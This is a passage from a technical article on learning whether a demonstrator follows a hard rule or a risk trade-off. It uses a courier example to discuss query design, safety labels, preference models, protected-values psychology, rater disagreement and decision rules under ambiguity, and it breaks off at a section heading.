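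The proof requires at least three different costs. With only two, every candidate picks the option with the lower chance of the higher cost, whatever its attitude to risk. A third cost creates a trade-off. Suppose one route has a 20% chance of minor damage, with a cost of 0.5, and another has an 8% chance of major damage, with a cost of 1. An agent that averages the cost over the worst tenth of outcomes scores the routes at 0.5 and 0.8 and prefers the first, while an agent that averages over the worst half scores them at 0.2 and 0.16 and prefers the second.

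Cheng and colleagues extend the result to multi-step tasks, where the observer also has to learn the discount factor. In both cases, they assume the true agent is on a finite list.

To update the list, they use regret, the extra risk that a candidate would see in the observed choice compared with its own best option. Each candidate's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_n \text{regret}_n\Big),$$

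where the sum runs over the questions so far and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weights respond. If the courier declines 8 units at a 5% chance of harm, the regret is 3 for both A and B, and with $\beta=1$ their weights fall to 5% of what they were. If it accepts 0.2 units at 0.5%, their regret is only 0.3 and they keep 74% of their weight. The second choice contradicts A and B just as clearly, but it would have been a cheap mistake.

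The observer can also use regret to choose the next question. Cheng and colleagues calculate how much each of two candidates would lose by making the other's choice, and score the question by the product of the two losses. For A and B at a 50% chance of harm, the product is $(50-g)(g-10)$. It is 300 at $g=20$ and peaks at 400 at $g=30$, midway between their thresholds. With a constant error rate, both offers would provide the same expected information, but the regret score is higher at $g=30$, where a careless answer is less likely.

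They tested two versions of this rule in simulation. One separates the two most probable candidates, and the other averages the score over all pairs, weighted by their current probabilities. With 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to converge on the true agent, while both versions of the rule were much faster. Even with perfect answers, 36 candidates can require six two-way questions, but most random questions reveal far less than a well-chosen one. Random questions eventually identify the true agent with probability 1, but thousands of questions are too many for a person to answer. The observer can reach a confident answer sooner by raising $\beta$, at the risk of settling on the wrong candidate.

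Cheng and colleagues also prove that, when the costs are known, a single question with as many options as there are candidates can identify the agent, as the four-route menu does for the couriers. Their simulations used only two options per question, partly because people may choose badly when they have too many options.

### Adding agents with limits

All of their candidates are risk attitudes. The family excludes even the risk attitude closest to a prohibition, that of an agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome. Adding C and D to the list changes the procedure in two ways.

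First, when updating, the observer should give constrained candidates an explicit error rate, as in the 10% example. Without one, a single accepted shortcut at a 5% chance of harm would permanently rule out both C and D, even if it was a slip, because a forbidden route has no finite regret under either. Cheng and colleagues suggest a related Bayesian approach for future work, in which better options are more likely to be chosen under each candidate, but not certain to be.

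The second change is to vary the outcomes in the questions as well as their probabilities. In the simulations, the observer varied only the probabilities. If the shortcut always earns 1 extra unit and the detour earns nothing extra, A, B and C all switch routes at a 1% chance of harm, so varying that chance alone will not separate them, but varying the reward will. If the courier declines 100 units at a 5% chance of harm, the regret is 95 for A and B, which makes a careless mistake a very poor explanation for the refusal.

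### Choosing what the demonstrator faces

In many tasks, the observer asks a question by setting up a situation and watching what the demonstrator does. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the worst-case model that Majumdar and colleagues fitted to drivers. Demonstrations narrow down the probability distributions that the driver might be guarding against, but many, such as the 31st and 47th in one simulated run, rule out nothing new.

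Chen and colleagues let the robot influence what happens next, as a lead car can by choosing when to brake. For each possible event, the algorithm predicts which distributions the expert's response might rule out, and it favors events that should differ most from earlier informative ones. In an example with three events, it assigned them probabilities of 51%, 31% and 17%. The next demonstration removed a region that the ordinary method had not explored after 47 demonstrations. In their experiments, the active method converged faster and varied less between runs.

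The method assumes that the expert's set of distributions stays fixed while the robot changes how often each event occurs. A real driver who sees the lead car brake more often may start to expect braking. The observer could then mistake a change in the driver's beliefs for risk aversion.

A similar approach can locate a constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses where each demonstration starts and ends. The demonstrator is known to want a short, smooth path, so where the path bends around something, it touches the boundary of a forbidden region. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to these points, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every location. It then finds a point on the likely boundary where the uncertainty is greatest and chooses a start and goal so that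 the next path should touch it.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random and counted how many sampled locations each method misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated vehicle | Locations checked | Wrong with chosen starts and goals | Wrong with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 2,500 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 2,500 | 0% | 0.88% |
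| Unicycle, third constraint | 2,500 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | 0.81% | 5.77% |

In the unicycle tests, most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles. The method also needs no unsafe demonstrations, which is an advantage on a physical robot.

But it assumes that a hard constraint exists and looks for its location. It places the start and goal as close to the obstacle as it safely can, so the detour is usually short and the demonstrator gives up little by taking it. An observer who wants to distinguish a penalty from a ban should move the start and goal so that the demonstrator gives up a lot by going around. The tests also used deterministic transitions, so they could not distinguish a ban from a rule that allows a small chance of harm.

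### Choosing the environment and the kind of answer

The observer may also choose among kinds of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four: a demonstration, a choice between two paths, a correction to the robot's path, and an emergency stop. Each one implies that some path is at least as good as another, which rules out some possible reward functions.

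When the learner received five pieces of feedback, all of the same kind, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one shows that the chosen action at every step is at least as good as the alternatives. But comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank two paths that the demonstrator would never take.

Forcing a choice between two shortcuts is useful for a courier that always takes the detour. Suppose one shortcut earns 1 unit at a 5% chance of harm and another earns 18 units at a 20% chance. Couriers with harm penalties of 100 and 150 units would decline both. If they had to take one, the first courier would choose the 18-unit shortcut and the second would choose the 1-unit shortcut. D's rule forbids both and doesn't rank them, so an observer should let the courier say that instead of choosing.

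Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment allows paths that differ in ways that paths in the first cannot. Their algorithm therefore picks environments first, then feedback. At each stage, it adds the environment or feedback that covers the most uncovered constraints on the reward.

They tested it on 50 small grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out ten of each to test the learned rewards on new layouts. With the same amount of feedback, the algorithm's rewards caused no loss in performance on the new plain grids and almost none on the lava grids, while randomly chosen feedback led to clearly worse behavior. The algorithm needed few environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 plain grids and 5.5 lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random selection. With emergency stops on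 the lava grids, which are less informative, it used 12 and random selection used 15. Random selection used slightly more environments but covered only a small fraction of the available constraints, so the choice of environments and feedback mattered more than their number.

These figures come from a teacher who already knows the true reward and selects feedback to convey it. An observer who doesn't know the reward has to average over the remaining candidate rewards, and will probably need more questions. Every true reward in the experiments was a weighted sum of features, with a large penalty for lava, and every move had a predictable result. The experiments are therefore little help in telling a penalty from a limit on risk.

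### When the true agent is not on the list

Cheng and colleagues tested a list of candidate CVaR levels that left out the agent's actual level, 0.24. The list held 21 evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so the closest candidate was off by only 0.02. With designed questions, the algorithm did poorly at first but then settled on the closest level, whereas with random questions it never settled. They count this in favor of designed questions, which is reasonable when a candidate is this close to the actual level.

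The same confidence is dangerous when the list omits a kind of agent. Suppose the observer lists only A and B, but the courier is D. The best question is the trip at $p=0.5$ and $g=20$, which A declines and B accepts. D also declines it, so after three refusals, with the 10% error rate, the observer gives A a probability of 99.9%. A copy of A would take a 5% chance of harming someone for 8 units, which D would never do.

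More questions of this kind will not expose the error. Asking about the trip at $p=0.05$ and $g=8$ would, but A and B both predict that the demonstrator will accept it, so the question's expected information is zero and the procedure never selects it. An observer should therefore reserve a few questions for cases where all the candidates predict the same answer. If A is right, the demonstrator has only a 1% chance of refusing that trip twice.

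Another safeguard is to add a candidate called "none of these" that answers every question at random. Suppose its probability starts at 5%, with A and B sharing the rest equally. After D's three refusals at $p=0.5$, it falls to 2%. Three refusals at $p=0.05$ and $g=8$ then raise it to 69%, so the observer knows to look for another kind of explanation. This safeguard still depends on the reserved questions, because without them the probability of "none of these" would keep falling.

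### Questions that would cause harm

Expected information doesn't measure what happens after the courier answers. If the observer runs the original two-question procedure on a real street with 100 couriers, 25 of each type, their first trips cause 2.5 harms in total on average. Their second trips cause another 12.6, nearly all from type B couriers taking trips with a 50% chance of harm.

Safer questions can provide much of the same information. The observer can separate A from B with the earlier harmless choice between 1 unit for certain and an even chance of 3, where only A gambles. An offer of 2 units at a 1.1% chance of harm is enough to separate those two from C and D. With both changes, 100 couriers would cause about 0.7 harms instead of 15.

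The safer questions rely on stronger assumptions. An offer at 1.1% works only if C's limit is 1%, since a courier with a 2% limit would accept it and look like A or B. The harmless gamble works only if the courier treats lost pay and injured pedestrians with the same kind of caution. Even 0.7 harms may be too many, in which case the observer has to use a simulator or ask what the courier would do.

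### Hypothetical and strategic answers

Hypothetical answers are safer but less reliable. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* recommends choices with real financial consequences, such as one between an even chance of \$100 or nothing and an even chance of \$70 or \$20. The second gamble pays \$5 less on average, so a person who picks it for real gives up expected earnings to reduce risk, while a person answering a questionnaire can pick it without giving up any money.

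The format of a question can also affect the answer. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* reports a randomized trial of the questionnaires that automated investment advisers use. The trial included a survey in which over 3,000 experienced American investors received two versions that differed only in the order of the response options. The order significantly affected both the adviser's assessment of a client's risk tolerance and the client's investment decisions.

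To detect these problems, the observer can ask some questions twice with the options reversed, and have the demonstrator make a few of the safest choices for real. If the stated and actual choices differ, the observer should raise the error rate for the hypothetical answers. If the differences are all in the same direction, the model also needs a term for the bias.

Choosing questions adaptively can also give the courier a reason to answer untruthfully, because its answers affect its later offers. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, warn that people in economic experiments may do this to get more profitable questions later. Suppose the observer keeps the chance of harm at 5% and raises the reward after every refusal. Courier A would gain from an offer of 6 units, but it may refuse in the hope of 8, then 10, and while it keeps refusing, it looks like C or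 D.

The observer can check for bargaining by mixing in questions that do not depend on earlier answers. A courier that refuses 6 units during the rising series but accepts them in a separate, final offer was probably bargaining. To remove the incentive, the observer can draw the one trip that counts at random from a list fixed in advance. The courier's earlier answer about that trip takes effect, or it answers then if it has not been asked. Refusing an offer can no longer improve the next one. This does not help with a demonstrator that wants to appear cautious, because its reward comes from the observer's conclusion.

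### When to stop asking

The observer should set a stopping rule before the first question, such as stopping once one candidate reaches 95% probability and correctly predicts the answers to the reserved questions. In the example with a 10% error rate, A reached 96% after four correct answers. The best remaining question was then worth 0.06 bits, about a ninth as much as the first question.

Stopping sooner may make sense if the remaining candidates would all behave the same way where the copy will work. If the chance of harm there never exceeds 10% and harm is the only risk, A and B always choose the same route, so an observer who has narrowed the list to those two has no reason to offer the trip at a 50% chance of harm.

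The observer should also stop asking questions if no candidate explanation predicts the demonstrator's answers about as well as the assumed error rate allows. More questions would only rank explanations that have already failed, so the observer should first revise the list of candidates.

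## Asking people what is acceptable

The questions so far asked what the courier would choose. A refusal shows only that the courier preferred something else at the time, and a large enough penalty can explain any finite list of refusals. The observer can also ask the courier directly whether an option is ever acceptable. If the courier says that no reward would justify a 5% chance of hitting someone, that statement covers every offer, including those too expensive to test, though the observer still has to decide how far to believe it.

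### What each form of feedback can separate

| Feedback | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label on an outcome | Violations from other events | Which courier it is, since all four think hitting someone is bad |
| Label on an act | A and B from C and D, if the reward is high enough to tempt A and B | Whether a higher reward would change the label |
| Label on a whole policy | A limit on each trip from a limit on the average | The reason for the limit |
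| Comparison of two trips | Large penalties from small ones | Whether either trip is allowed |
| Stop signal | Situations the rater wants to end from the rest | Whether the act was forbidden or just a bad bargain |
| Stated maximum probability | C from D, and both from A and B if asked at two rewards | Whether the courier keeps to it |
| Stated sufficient compensation | A and B from C and D, and A from B at high probabilities | Whether "none" means a prohibition or a refusal to name a price |
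| Reasons | A ban on the street from a ban on the harm, and caution from a mistaken belief | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Labels on whole policies can distinguish a limit on average risk from a limit on the risk of each trip. A courier that takes the 5% shortcut on one trip in five causes harm on 1% of trips. Someone who limits average risk to 1% would call this policy acceptable, but agent C would not, because each shortcut exceeds C's limit for a single trip. Labels on single trips can't show this difference, because the rater has no average to judge.

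A learning algorithm may not treat a stop signal as a prohibition, even though it seems to express one. Larian and colleagues model a stop as a noisy choice between halting and continuing, in which the more rewarding option is more likely. If halting is worth as much as the detour, a rater with A's penalty stops the 5% shortcut about 98% of the time, as often as the earlier noisy courier avoided it, while a rater with D's rule always stops it. From either rater, the algorithm learns only that halting was better than continuing.

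The form of the question can also change the judgment. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated a decision to harm on its own, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they evaluated both options together, total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. An observer who asks people to label single decisions may therefore find more rules and fewer trade-offs than one who asks the same people to compare options.

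### Six questions for the courier

The following questions use several of these forms. The answers assume that each courier knows its own rule and reports it honestly.

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At a 5% chance of harm, how much extra reward would be enough for you to take the shortcut? | More than 5 | More than 5 | No amount | No amount |
| 2. For 1 extra unit, what chance of harm would you accept? | Below 1% | Below 1% | Up to 1% | None |
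| 3. For 20 extra units, what chance of harm would you accept? | Below 20% | Any | Up to 1% | None |
| 4. For 1 extra unit, would you take a 5% shortcut on one trip in five? | No | No | No | No |
| 5. If the street were empty, would you take the shortcut for 1 extra unit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Why do you decline 1 unit at a 5% chance of harm? | The likely harm outweighs the reward | The worst trips would be too bad | 5% is over my limit | Someone could get hurt |

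Question 3 alone separates the four couriers. Question 2 shows whether the accepted risk depends on the reward, which matters if the courier isn't one of these four. For example, a penalized courier with a penalty of 2,000 would also answer "below 1%" to question 3, but it would answer "below 0.05%" to question 2.

Questions 4 and 5 also help identify couriers outside the list. A yes to question 4 suggests a limit on the average, and a no to question 5 suggests a ban on the street itself. Question 1 is a consistency check. A courier that would take a 5% risk for 6 units, but no more than a 1% risk for 20, has misunderstood a question or doesn't know its own rule.

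### Learning a cost from safety labels

Researchers have begun to train robots on labels of this kind. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the reward is known and that each step, meaning a combination of state and action, is either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1). After each round of training, an evaluator watches some of the robot's runs and labels segments of them. A segment can be any length from one step to the whole run, and it is unsafe if it contains any unsafe step.

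An unsafe label on a long segment doesn't show which step was at fault. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, but over hundreds of steps this product collapses toward zero and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe approaches

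$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. The algorithm gives the step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so the method always identifies it. But the method may also classify a safe step as unsafe. Suppose a courier drives down a harmless lane on 100 trips and continues over a dangerous crossing on 60 of them. If the evaluator labels whole trips, the lane's estimated probability of being safe is 40%, and the algorithm treats it as unsafe. Labeling each step separately removes the error. These errors only overstate the cost, so a robot that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. However, the robot may be too cautious, and if it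 avoids the lane, it will collect no new labels there to correct the mistake.

To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm submits only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states, so it makes fewer requests as the robot finds fewer new situations. In tests with similar numbers of requests, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing the runs the classifier was least certain about.

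Chirra and colleagues tested seven tasks with a cost limit of zero and four with a cost limit of 35 or 40 per run. The table compares robots that learned the cost from labels (averages over six runs) with the best run of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. For tasks with a limit of zero, the cost columns give the share of steps with a violation.

| Task | Limit | Reward, learned cost | Reward, known cost | True cost, learned | True cost, known |
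|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 0 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Circling within boundaries | 0 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 40 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| Same goal task with a car | 40 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Pushing a box past obstacles | 35 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

In seven of the eleven tasks, the learned cost led to about 80% or more of the reward earned with the known cost. A four-legged robot trained on a cost learned with a simpler robot also did about as well as one trained on the true cost. Constraints learned from demonstrations can reflect the demonstrator's physical limits, such as weak brakes, but here the labels applied to the steps themselves, and the researchers left information about the robot's body out of the cost.

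In the experiments, the system learned which steps were unsafe, but the user supplied the limit on them. A collision gets the same unsafe label whether the robot is allowed 40 per run or none, so these labels cannot distinguish a hard prohibition from a limited allowance.

The experiments also used a script instead of human raters to produce labels from the true cost. With a limit of zero, the script labeled whole runs and produced roughly 650 to 4,200 labels per task. In the goal and pushing tasks, where contact with obstacles was brief, it labeled every step. The basic goal task used about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million labels.

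### Why rankings don't fix a limit

People may find it easier to compare two runs than to judge every step. The usual model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers run 1 to run 2 as

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the runs' total costs. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the cost of every run changes nothing, and comparisons alone can't show where the limit lies. They may not reveal the size of the costs either. If raters sometimes make mistakes, the frequency of mistakes gives some idea of how far apart two runs are. If raters always prefer the cheaper run, their answers reveal only the order.

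Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add a label to each run showing whether its total cost was within the limit. They treat this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost they set to zero. This determines the position of the limit but still doesn't determine the average cost.

For example, suppose a robot's runs cause damage of 0, 1 or 30 units with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the average must not exceed 2. Subtracting this limit gives true costs of $-2$, $-1$ and 28, which average 1.2, so the robot breaks the constraint. Learned costs of $-2$, $-1$ and 1 would fit every comparison and every label equally well, but they average $-1.5$, so the robot would appear well within the limit.

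Li and colleagues argue that this kind of underestimate is common. One failure often leads to others, so true costs have a long upper tail, but the standard model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution. They add a "dead zone" to the training objective, which pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above a positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. They also reward the model for spreading out its costs, which gives the robot a clearer signal to learn from.

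They compared the true costs of the trained robots on six simulated tasks. The three navigation tasks show the largest differences:

| Task | Limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Standard Bradley–Terry | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

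The robot trained with the dead zone stayed within each limit on average, and on the goal task it earned nearly the same reward as one trained with the true cost (23.4 against 23.5). The robot trained with Chirra and colleagues' method earned only 5.8. The method did much better in the original study, which used millions of single-step labels and a looser limit. Here every method had 20,000 queries, and Li and colleagues attribute the method's excessive caution to labels on long segments.

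On the button task, the standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and the dead-zone model 80%, yet the robot using the standard model exceeded the average cost limit by more than a quarter. High accuracy on safety labels is therefore weak evidence that a robot will stay within that limit.

The dead zone improves the estimate, but the labels do not determine how large it should be. In the example, the learned cost of the worst runs would have to rise from 1 to above 16 before the robot appeared unsafe. Li and colleagues start with a fixed $\delta$ and later adjust it so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labeled share. But that share would be 10% whether the worst runs caused 3 units of damage or 30. In their tests, $\delta=1$ worked best, but they could check this only because they knew the true costs.

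Their method learns both the cost function and the limit, but it assumes a soft constraint on expected cost. This assumption fits poorly with labels on single runs. If a rater with D's rule labels every risky run unsafe, the robot may still make some of those runs as long as enough safe runs keep the average cost within the limit. The labels in the robot and driving tests came from the true costs and contained no mistakes. Only a preliminary test on a small language model used human preferences, and its results were promising.

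### When people say "never"

Psychologists call a value protected if people say they won't trade it for anything else, however large the benefit. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that such values come from rules about actions rather than concern about consequences alone. In five studies, resistance to trade-offs went together with a sense of moral obligation, anger at the idea of trading, and less concern for how much harm an action did. These patterns held even when the experimenters could not tell which values a participant was rating, so a wish to impress the experimenters can't fully explain them.

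Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether protected values also hold for very small risks. They asked 49 people to play a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Each case combined a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, with a harm, such as a fatal allergy in one of every million people who ate the wheat. Participants also chose statements about each case. The researchers counted a value as protected if the person would accept the wheat only if it caused no harm, or would reject it even then. A stricter definition also required the person to call the action or the risk immoral.

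The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 17% |

Many people who said "never" therefore accepted a tiny chance of harm. The strict column comes from only 12 people, but another experiment with 52 participants and ten other issues gave a similar result. One way participants in that experiment could express a protected value was to say that something should be allowed "only if there is no chance of any harm", which is almost exactly D's rule. People with protected values still accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single harm more than half the time.

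Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat such small probabilities as zero. This would make them chance-constrained agents with a very low limit. But at a 1 in 10 million chance of harm, approval in protected cases fell from 43% when the benefit was certain to 13% when it had a 10% chance. An agent like C would accept any gain within its limit, so at least some participants seem to have weighed the benefit. Others may have had a prohibition, since participants in the wheat study still refused in most protected cases even at the lowest risk.

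Some people say "never" because they haven't thought of a case that would change their mind. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine a benefit large enough to justify each action. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for the items they had thought about and stayed about the same for the rest. In most of the exceptions, the benefit was of the same kind as the harm, such as lives saved for lives lost. A courier that refuses a 5% risk for any amount of pay might accept it to deliver medicine that would save someone's life, so the observer should ask about both kinds of benefit.

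Asking people for a price can itself offend them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded with moral outrage to "taboo trade-offs", which put a monetary value on sacred values, those a community treats as infinitely important. They theorize that merely considering such a trade can make people feel tainted. Someone who says that no compensation is enough may therefore be refusing to take part in the exercise, and their answer to a question about probability may be more informative.

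### What drove the demonstrator and what a robot may do

People also break their own rules. Someone may endorse the speed limit but exceed it when late. Baron and Leshner argue that the value still matters despite such lapses, because people may want public decisions to follow the values they hold on reflection. People who learn that they have violated a value may regret the action rather than give up the value. Tetlock and colleagues similarly distinguish the preferences a community expresses from those its members reveal through their choices.

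This reply is weaker against the wheat results, because both the rule and its exceptions were judgments about what to allow, and no one gave in to temptation. The fairest way to resolve such a conflict is to show the person both answers and ask which one they want to change.

Explaining the courier's behavior is different from deciding what a robot should be allowed to do. Agent A takes a 5% risk of harming someone for 8 units because it has a penalty of 100 per harm. A copy with that penalty would predict A's behavior perfectly, but the people on the street might find that behavior intolerable. They might also allow a robot to take a 0.5% risk that agent D would refuse. When the courier's conduct and statements disagree, an observer trying to predict its behavior should give more weight to its conduct. To decide what a robot may do, the observer needs the considered judgments of the people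 affected. Chirra et al. and Li et al. deal only with what a robot may do, since their labels are judgments of the robot's own runs and there is no demonstrator whose behavior needs explaining.

A demonstrator may sincerely hold a rule without meaning it to apply to a robot. Baron and Spranca found that protected values tend to be agent-relative, meaning that they apply more to a person's own actions than to the actions of others. Someone who would never risk hitting a pedestrian might still let a robot take a small risk, or might be stricter with a robot. The observer should therefore ask about the robot explicitly.

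The question should also state how often the robot will act. Baron and Leshner point out that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. If each trip has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm, a fleet that makes 10 million trips a year would cause about one harm a year. Someone may accept that risk for a single trip because it seems negligible, but not accept it for the whole fleet.

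### Wording and hindsight

"Unacceptable" can mean "not worth it" or "wrong at any price". Agent A might use the word in the first sense and agent D in the second, so the observer should ask separately whether the courier would take the shortcut and whether doing so would be wrong. "Never" is also ambiguous. When Baron and Leshner offered a range of answers, participants said in 38% of cases that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 28%, they called it unacceptable as a general rule but allowed exceptions if people were sure enough. An observer who asked only a yes-or-no question could record both answers as prohibitions.

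Other details of a question also affect the answer:

- **Order.** In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people with protected values accepted 36% of the risky options if they judged these first, but only 18% if they answered the questions about their values first.
- **Gains and losses.** *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to obtain a gain. The observer could describe the shortcut both as earning 1 extra unit and as avoiding a loss of 1.
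- **Method.** *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* found that people with protected values were less sensitive to quantities than others under one method of asking and more sensitive under another.
- **Duties to act.** In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, protected values were more often duties to act than prohibitions. A courier with urgent medicine may think it wrong to take the shortcut and also wrong to arrive late, and a question about the shortcut alone would miss this.

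Raters who know how a trip ended may judge the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of risky decisions and their outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 participants. Everyone read about a heart operation with an 8% death rate, but some were told it had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those told it had succeeded rated the decision to operate about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said outcomes should not count.

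This bias could make a risky act look safe. If raters judge the courier's 5% shortcut only by how each trip ended, they will approve of it 95% of the time. A classifier that uses the majority label would then classify the shortcut as safe, even if every rater would have forbidden it in advance. The observer should show raters the odds and the choice, record their judgment, and only then reveal the outcome.

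### When raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and collecting more labels helps average it out. But people can also disagree because they hold different rules, and more labels would only measure that division more precisely. Tetlock and colleagues, for example, expected political groups to differ greatly in which trade-offs they consider taboo, with libertarians accepting most voluntary exchanges and Marxists objecting even to some routine market transactions.

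Averaging these answers can produce a rule that nobody holds. If three residents would accept at most a 0%, 1% and 5% chance that a robot causes harm, the average is 2%, which is too high for two of them and stricter than the third requires. Averaging the compensation people would accept is no use if no amount is enough for one of them, because, as Baron and Leshner note, one infinite value makes the average infinite.

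The learning methods have similar problems. If 70% of raters always prefer the detour and 30% always prefer the shortcut, a Bradley–Terry model fits a modest cost difference of 0.85, the same as if every rater had a weak preference and chose the detour 70% of the time. If several people label the same step, Chirra and colleagues' cutoff of one half amounts to a majority vote, so a prohibition held by 40% of them has no effect on the learned cost. As with trip logs from several couriers, the observer should fit a rule to each person before combining the results. The people responsible for the robot should then choose explicitly between a majority vote, the strictest rule and some compromise, rather than let the training method determine the choice.

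## Choosing a policy while the explanations remain tied

Suppose the observer has watched the courier decline offers of 1 to 4 extra units at a 5% chance of harm. The observer can't run more trips or ask more questions, and agents A, B, C and D all fit this record. The company still has to program a second robot, which will sometimes face a shortcut worth 8 units at the same 5% chance of harm. A and B would take the shortcut, and C and D would not.

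### Check whether the tie matters

The observer should first list the trips the new robot will make and work out which route it would take under each remaining explanation. At a 5% chance of harm, all four agents take the detour for any offer up to 4 units. On nights when the street is empty, all four take the shortcut. The robot can do the same without anyone knowing the courier's motive, so only the 8-unit trips need a further decision.

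The observer can also drop an option if another is at least as good under every explanation and better under at least one. For example, the observer can drop an alley that earns 5 units at a 6% chance of harm, because the 8-unit shortcut is better under A and B, and both routes are forbidden under C and D. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect this principle, called dominance. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

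This check must use the new robot's own numbers. A and D both decline 4.9 units at a 5% chance of harm, but at 4.8%, A accepts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, unless the observer restricts the class of rewards, many standard models of behavior leave too much ambiguity to guarantee good results after even a tiny change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

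### Compare the costs of the two mistakes

At $p=0.05$ and $g=8$, the shortcut is worth 3 units more than the detour under both A's penalty and B's CVaR. Under C or D, the shortcut breaks a rule. A robot that takes the detour loses 3 units if the courier has no rule, while one that takes the shortcut loses $K$ units if the courier has one. Here $K$ is the loss from breaking the rule, net of any value the 8 units would still have.

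With equal odds on the two views, the shortcut's expected advantage is $0.5\times3-0.5\times K$, so the detour is better if $K$ exceeds 3. If the probability of a rule is $q$, the detour is better when

$$K>\frac{3(1-q)}{q}.$$

At $q=0.1$ the cost would have to exceed 27, and at $q=0.9$ only a third of a unit.

The company can't infer $K$ from the demonstrations, because neither C nor D specifies how bad it is to break its rule. If $K$ were infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance that there is a prohibition would determine the choice on every trip. The company therefore needs either a finite value for $K$ from the people who would bear the risk or a decision rule that doesn't use $K$.

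Expected value is one of several decision rules. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option could fall short of the best choice under the true explanation. A veto excludes any option that is prohibited under at least one remaining explanation. The table applies these rules to the 8-unit trip.

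| Decision rule | If $K=2$ | If $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal odds | Shortcut | Detour |
| Expected value, 10% chance of a rule | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Maximin | Detour | Detour |
| Minimax regret, same route every time | Shortcut | Detour |
| Minimax regret, randomizing allowed | Shortcut on 60% of trips | Shortcut on 23% of trips |
| Veto | Detour | Detour |

Maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, though *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that people sometimes confuse them. Maximin chooses the detour whenever $K$ is above zero, however much reward the robot gives up. Minimax regret also counts the lost 3 units as a mistake.

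Minimax regret can also recommend randomizing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives this for treatment decisions. When the data leave open whether a treatment helps or hurts, minimax regret randomizes between treating and not treating to balance the regret from each possible error. For the courier, this means taking the shortcut with probability $3/(3+K)$. This is a poor compromise if D's rule is the true one, because the robot would knowingly break that rule on 23% of trips even at $K=10$.

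### Averaging over the rewards that fit

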